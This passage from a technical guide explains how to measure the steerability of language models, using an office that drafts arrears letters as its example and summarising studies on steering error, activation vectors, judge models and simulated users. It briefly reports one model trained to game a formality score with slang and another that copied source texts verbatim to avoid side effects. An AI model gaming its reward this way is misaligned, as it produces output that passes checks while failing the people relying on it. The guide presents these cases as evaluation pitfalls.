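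Experts in a subject may steer better than novices even if they know little about AI. In *Expertise Elevates AI Usage* (Eisenmann, Karjus and colleagues, 2025), 50 professional artists and 49 other people wrote prompts to copy pictures that the same model had made. The artists' copies were closer by 0.03 on a scale where identical pictures score 1, a small but statistically significant difference. Previous experience with AI had no reliable effect. In ArtWhisperer, players who named the famous person or landmark in a target needed fewer prompts. The operator should therefore recruit both new and experienced housing staff and report their results separately, since a slider might help someone who doesn't yet know how a formal arrears letter should sound.

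A single session shows how well clerks do at first, but not what they learn from using the assistant every day. Jahani and colleagues gave people at most 25 minutes and called for longer studies. The operator could repeat the test after six weeks with new letters, dividing the letters randomly between sessions so that one set isn't easier.

The model may change during those weeks, so the operator should also rerun the clerks' original instructions at the end. Suppose the letters averaged 5.0 in the first week. In the sixth week, letters from the original instructions average 5.6 and letters from the clerks' new instructions average 6.5. Changes in the model then account for 0.6 points of the improvement, and the clerks' changes to the instructions account for 0.9.

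## Testing steerability automatically

An operator can rerun clerks' old instructions on a new model without involving the clerks. Software can also write the requests, so the operator can try thousands of them overnight after every change to the system prompt. Someone still has to decide beforehand which properties of a letter matter and how to measure them. The software's requests may also differ from what clerks would type, and its scores may differ from the clerks' own judgments.

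### Texts and requests as points

Chang and colleagues score each text on a few attributes from 0 to 1, so each text is a point in what they call goal-space. Suppose the attributes are formality and length, and a letter starts at (0.4, 0.5). A clerk wants it more formal but the same length, so her request is the point (0.7, 0.5). The model returns a letter at (0.6, 0.3), which is more formal, though less so than she asked, and much shorter.

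Call the source $z_0$, the request $z^*$ and the output $\hat z$. The steering error is the straight-line distance between the request and the output:

$$\lVert z^*-\hat z\rVert=\sqrt{(0.7-0.6)^2+(0.5-0.3)^2}=0.22.$$

The difference $z^*-\hat z$ has one part, $e_\parallel$, along the direction of the requested change and another, $e_\perp$, at right angles to it. The clerk asked for a change in formality alone, so the sizes of these parts are 0.1 and 0.2. Dividing the first by the size of the requested change gives miscalibration, and dividing the second by the size of the actual change gives the sideways share, which measures side effects:

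$$\text{miscalibration}=\frac{\lVert e_\parallel\rVert}{\lVert z^*-z_0\rVert}=\frac{0.1}{0.3}=0.33,\qquad \text{sideways share}=\frac{\lVert e_\perp\rVert}{\lVert \hat z-z_0\rVert}=\frac{0.2}{0.28}=0.71.$$

The letter fell a third short of the requested change. The sideways share is the sine of the angle between the requested and actual movements, so 0.71 means the letter moved at 45 degrees to the direction the clerk wanted.

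Neither fraction is enough alone. If the model had hardly changed the letter, returning one at (0.41, 0.51), the sideways share would still be 0.71, although the unrequested change would be too small to notice. The steering error would be 0.29, almost entirely because the letter didn't become more formal.

### Results on 2,048 requests

Chang and colleagues used formulas to measure reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length, so that a high error could not be due to erratic scoring by a model acting as judge. The formality formula, for example, compares the share of nouns, adjectives, prepositions and articles with the share of pronouns, verbs, adverbs and interjections.

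The researchers took 64 texts from news articles, Reddit posts, novels and television recaps, and made 32 requests for each. Each request asked for changes of between 0.1 and 0.7 in three attributes and no change in the fourth. A template turned the request into words, such as "make this slightly more formal", using "slightly" for changes below 0.2 and "much" for those above 0.5. The researchers grouped the scores into the same bands, so that a model didn't lose marks for missing an exact number.

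The largest Llama model, Llama 3.3 70B, had a median steering error of 0.452, compared with 0.770 for targets picked at random. Its median sideways share was 0.718, the lowest of any model tested with one attempt per request. Movement in random directions in four dimensions would have a median share of about 0.91, so the model was following the requests, but loosely. Larger models were better at changing a text by the right amount, but their side effects were barely smaller. Median miscalibration fell from 0.667 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.455 for the 70B version.

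When asked to make a text harder to read, Llama 3.3 70B also made it more formal. Its median error was 0.404 when it was asked to change reading difficulty and formality in the same direction, and 0.535 when it was asked to change them in opposite directions, such as by making a letter more formal but easier to read.

The researchers tried three remedies. Rewording the prompt helped bring the amount of change closer to what was requested, but it didn't help with side effects. For Llama 3.1 8B, median miscalibration fell from 0.667 to 0.444 when the prompt suggested specific edits and no longer told the model to leave everything else alone, but the share of change that was unrequested stayed high.

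Picking the best of several attempts worked better. With four attempts per request, the same small model reached a median error of 0.404, lower than GPT-4.1's 0.429 with one attempt. Each further doubling of the attempts lowered the error by at most 0.031. So the model can produce better texts than it usually does, and part of its error is a steerability gap. But a clerk can't easily use this method, because the software picked the best text by measuring each one's distance from an exactly specified target.

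For the third remedy, the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B with reinforcement learning, using a low steering error as the reward. They simplified the task to reading difficulty and formality, with one of the two changing in each request. These are averages over 1,024 requests about texts the model hadn't trained on:

| Version | Steering error | Miscalibration | Sideways share |
|---|---|---|---|
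| Before training | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
| Before training, best of 128 attempts | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
| After training | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |
| After training only to avoid side effects | 0.386 | 1.463 | 0.025 |

One attempt from the trained model beat the best of 128 attempts from the original. The gain came from changing texts by the right amount rather than from reducing side effects, since the sideways share rose slightly. The original model had kept its sideways share low partly by copying the source word for word in 13% of cases, which avoids side effects but also ignores the request.

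Chang and colleagues also report that training almost closed the gap in side effects between requests that move the two attributes together and requests that move them apart. The gap closed mainly because the model got worse at the easier requests, whose average sideways share rose from 0.216 to 0.322, though some of that rise may be because the model no longer copied. The average for the harder requests fell only from 0.330 to 0.317.

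The trained model also learned to satisfy the formula for formality. When asked to make one news story less formal, it changed "thrust into the limelight" to "totally getting roasted", and interjections rose from 0.1% to 7.4% of the words. The filler made the sentences longer, which raised the reading difficulty from a school grade of 9.9 to 12.6. An operator that trained its assistant on this score might get letters that pass the test but would embarrass the office if sent.

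All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and nobody appears to have published a rerun with 2026 frontier models. Newer studies have extended the method to finer control and other traits, but they used small open models, so they don't show how well the best current assistants would do.

### From a broad aim to an exact phrase

*How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* tests requests at three levels: a general quality, a way of achieving it, and an exact feature of the text. For example, someone who wants more redundant text could ask the model to be redundant, to restate each point in other words, or to include the characters "(i.e.,". The test covers 72 targets in personality, sentiment and language.

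A judge model, GPT-4.1 mini, scored each answer from 0 to 4 for how well it showed the target, how well it followed the user's instruction and how fluent it was. The researchers combined the three scores $a$, $b$ and $c$ with the harmonic mean,

$$\frac{3}{1/a+1/b+1/c},$$

which punishes a single bad score. An answer with 4, 4 and 1 gets 2, whereas its ordinary average would be 3. These are the results for Google's Gemma 2 9B, averaged over the three kinds of behaviour:

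| Means of steering | General quality | Way of achieving it | Exact feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.19 | 1.18 | 0.07 |
| Written instruction | 2.96 | 3.21 | 3.12 |
| Vector from average activations | 3.00 | 2.85 | 0.09 |
| Vector trained for the purpose | 3.02 | 2.72 | 1.92 |

At the first level, instructions and vectors did about equally well. At the third, the simple vector did no better than no steering, while the instruction worked as well as before. The simple vector failed in the same way on the other two models. This agrees with what Fan and colleagues found for emojis and capital letters. An operator who tests only general qualities could therefore choose a slider for a job that needs an instruction.

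The test used single requests with one target each. Its judge could also give too much or too little credit for exact features, although a plain text search would find a feature like "(i.e.," without error.

### Two traits at once

Clerks usually want a letter to have several traits, and models often control each trait less well when a request names two. Labroo, Sheth and colleagues (2026), in *Funny or Persuasive, but Not Both*, asked three open models with 11 to 14 billion parameters to write at five levels of a trait, from 0 for none to 4 for the maximum. They paired humour with persuasiveness, clarity with politeness, and formality with assertiveness, because people can tell the traits in each pair apart and might want to set them separately.

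GPT-4.1 compared the five texts two at a time and so put them in order. The researchers then calculated the Spearman correlation between the requested order and the judged one. With five texts it is

$$\rho = 1-\frac{\sum d^2}{20},$$

where $d$ is the difference between a text's requested and judged rank. If the judge swaps the texts at levels 1 and 2, each is off by one place, and the correlation is 1 − 2/20 = 0.9. A perfect order scores 1, and a random order averages 0.

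These are some of the correlations for short arguments, first with one trait in the prompt and then with the second trait held at a fixed level:

| Trait | Llama 11B | Gemma 12B | Qwen 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humour alone | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Humour, with persuasiveness fixed | 0.51 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Persuasiveness alone | 0.81 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Persuasiveness, with humour fixed | 0.58 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
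| Formality alone | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Formality, with assertiveness fixed | 0.56 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

The drop was large for Llama and much smaller for the other two, which hardly lost any control of formality. But Llama controlled the politeness of an argument equally well with and without a level for clarity (0.76 in both cases). It couldn't control clarity even when that was the only quality it was asked to control (the correlation was −0.02).

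Part of the drop may come from the judge, which might rank humour less accurately in texts that are also meant to persuade. Three people checked the judge's rankings and mostly agreed, with a total score of 14 out of 18, but they saw only texts written with one trait in the prompt. A rank correlation also doesn't measure how far apart the texts are. A model scores 1 if the judge puts its letters in the right order, even if the most formal letter is barely more formal than the least formal one, so the measure can miss severe miscalibration.

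*A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles* (2026) also reports worse results with two traits, but it counts an output as a success only if both are right, which makes some drop inevitable. If a model gets the tone right in 80% of letters and the topic right in 80%, and the two are independent, it gets both right in only 64%. Scoring each trait separately, as Labroo and colleagues did, is a better test of whether one request interferes with another.

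### How far a prompt can move a persona

The index of Miehling and colleagues, which compares a model's answers before and after steering, can show whether a model resists change more in one direction than in the other. The full calculation uses distributions of answers: $p$ for the unsteered model, and $p_k^+$ for the model after $k$ statements in favour of a trait such as conscientiousness. The upward index is

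$$\gamma_k^+=\frac{W(p,\hat p^+)-W(p_k^+,\hat p^+)}{W(\hat p^+,\hat p^-)}.$$

Here $\hat p^+$ is the distribution the model would have if every answer favoured the trait, and $\hat p^-$ is the one it would have if every answer opposed it. $W$ is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into another. The numerator is therefore the baseline's distance from $\hat p^+$ minus the distance that remains after steering.

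A model may move little because it has little room to move or because it responds weakly to the instruction. In the earlier example, the letters had a baseline formality of 0.7, the upward index was 0.1 and the downward index was 0.5. Dividing each index by the room available gives 0.1/0.3 = 33% upward and 0.5/0.7 = 71% downward. This model therefore has less room above its baseline and also responds less strongly to instructions to move up.

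With one statement, Llama 3 8B moved by an average of 0.22 towards a trait and 0.56 away from it. IBM's Granite 7B moved by 0.05 towards a trait and 0.16 away. More statements usually moved a model further, though for some models they sometimes weakened the effect. The more advanced models levelled off after fewer statements. The index can be positive or negative because a model can also move in the wrong direction.

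Newer work suggests that an operator can't predict this resistance from the baseline. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026) examined models that showed no preference between two options when nobody tried to influence them. In 44% of these triage cases, it was significantly easier to push the model towards one option than the other. Some attempts backfired. The operator should therefore test "more formal" and "less formal" separately, even if the assistant's usual letters are in the middle of the scale.

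### Simulated users

The tests so far send one request and score one answer, whereas a clerk reads the draft and sends another request. A model acting as a simulated user, like the one that commented on Magentic-UI's plans, can hold the whole conversation and then rate the result. The operator can repeat this test on every new version of the assistant.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, checked how closely such models resemble people. They used τ-bench, which tests a customer-service agent on requests about flights and shopping, normally with a model playing the customer. The researchers gave the same 165 tasks to 451 people and compared these people with 31 simulators.

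To compare behaviour, they calculated how often people and simulators did things such as express uncertainty. If people do something at a rate $H$ and a simulator at a rate $M$, the score is

$$\frac{2\min(M,H)}{M+H}\times 100.$$

If people show annoyance in 20% of conversations and a simulator does in 5%, the simulator scores 2 × 5/(20 + 5) × 100 = 40. An overall index averages four behaviour scores with one for how often the agent succeeds and one for the ratings it receives. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0 out of 100, while separate groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7.

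Simulators were too cooperative. They tended to give all the information at the start, showed little real uncertainty, and quietly changed course instead of objecting when the agent made a mistake. Agents therefore succeeded more often with simulated customers than with people. Simulators also rated the agent higher than people did, and GPT-5.1's overall ratings were too high by 18% of the scale. Choosing a more capable model doesn't reliably solve this, since outside the GPT series general ability did not predict how closely a simulator resembled people.

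The people in this study were also playing assigned roles, so a customer who has really missed a flight may differ from the simulators even more. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) cites further evidence that tests with simulators estimate an agent's performance poorly and hide differences between demographic groups.

A simulated housing office clerk who states every requirement in the first message will make the assistant look easier to steer than it is. Simulated users are more useful for finding faults than for measuring steerability, because an assistant that can't satisfy a patient clerk who explains everything will probably fail with a hurried one. The operator can make the simulation more realistic by starting it from messages that clerks really typed, including vague ones.

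### Model judges

A judge model can score qualities that have no formula, but its scores need checking. Chang and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B to compare pairs of texts and checked its answers against their formulas. The two agreed about 73% of the time on formality, 84% on length and 67% on variety of vocabulary. Where they disagreed on formality, either could be wrong, because the formula's count of nouns is a crude measure.

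It is reasonable to expect a judge model to agree with people about as often as they agree with one another. For *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026), researchers labelled stories for qualities such as completeness, genre and tone. A judge model agreed with their combined verdict 89.9% of the time, and they agreed with one another 91.6% of the time. They agreed less about genre, tone and style than about whether a story was complete, so an operator should expect more disagreement about a letter's formality than about whether it answers the tenant's question.

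The order of the texts can matter too. When Labroo and colleagues had a judge rank all five texts at once, one model ranked the first text last in 67% of the humour tests, compared with the 20% expected by chance. They switched to comparing pairs and showed each pair in both orders. If the judge prefers whichever text comes first, the two answers cancel out and count as a tie.

Even an accurate check can measure the wrong thing. In τ-bench, software checks the final state of a database to determine whether the agent succeeded. Zhou and colleagues found that the result was largely unrelated to how people rated the interaction.

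### Building a test set

For the housing assistant, the operator might choose length, formality and reading difficulty as attributes, because clerks ask to change them. Code can count words and calculate reading difficulty, and a judge model can score formality. The set should include some attributes that are hard to change, because a steering method can look good when tested only on easy ones. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026), steering vectors raised the hyperbole score by more than 40 points in two open models, but in one of those models a humour vector lowered the humour score by 27 points.

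The office should base its scales on its own letters. In their experiment, Chang and colleagues used a length scale that ran from 78 words at 0 to 1,509 words at 1. On that scale, cutting a letter from 250 words to 125 would be a change of only 0.09, smaller than any they requested. If the office's letters run from 100 to 600 words, the same cut is a change of 0.25 on the office's own scale.

The operator then lists the possible requests. Each of the three attributes can go up, go down or stay the same, which gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 combinations, or 26 without the one that changes nothing. Trying each on 20 letters gives 520 requests. Most clerks may never ask for a longer letter in plainer words, but the colleague who writes to elderly tenants does. Suppose common combinations make up 95% of real requests and have an average error of 0.2, while rare ones have an error of 0.6. The average weighted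 by use is 0.22, barely above the error for common combinations, so the operator should also report the error for each combination.

Some requests will be impossible. Chang and colleagues kept every target within the range of each attribute, so they never asked for an extreme text to become more extreme, but some combinations of values may still be unachievable. For example, a letter with an appeal deadline, a sum owed and an explanation may not fit into 100 words. The operator can generate 100 letters for each doubtful request and check whether any comes close to the target. If one does, the assistant is able to write such a letter, and its usual failure to do so is a steerability gap. If none does, a member of staff should try to write one. If she succeeds, the assistant has a producibility gap. If she can't, the operator should remove the request from the set.

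A letter can score well on length, formality and reading difficulty even if a phone number has disappeared from it. The operator therefore has to list what should stay fixed, including names, dates, sums and the meaning of the decision, and compare every new letter with its source. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) also compares models with and without steering on language quality, general ability and safety. This comparison is most important when steering changes a model's activations. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) measured how steering each of 67 behaviours affected the others in three open models. Side effects were common, and steering one behaviour often changed another without the reverse being true. The researchers could largely predict these effects before steering, which would help an operator decide what to check first.

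As with the comparison view, the operator needs some rewrites with no requested change, to show how much letters vary by chance. The operator should count exact copies separately. Otherwise, a model that returns every letter unchanged will seem to have excellent control.

The last step is to compare the automatic test with a study of real clerks, such as the one in which they reproduce known letters and write some of their own. Suppose a new system prompt lowers the average steering error from 0.40 to 0.25 in the automatic test, but clerks' ratings of their letters rise only from 5.0 to 5.1 out of 7. To find out why, the operator can measure how far the letters clerks got with their own instructions are from the known letters. If that error is still 0.40, the prompt helps with the template's wording but not with the way clerks write, and the operator should replace the template with clerks'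 phrases. If the error has fallen to 0.25, the letters are closer to the targets but clerks don't care much, so the test is measuring the wrong attributes. The operator should then ask clerks what was wrong with the letters they rated lowest and add their answers to the list of attributes.
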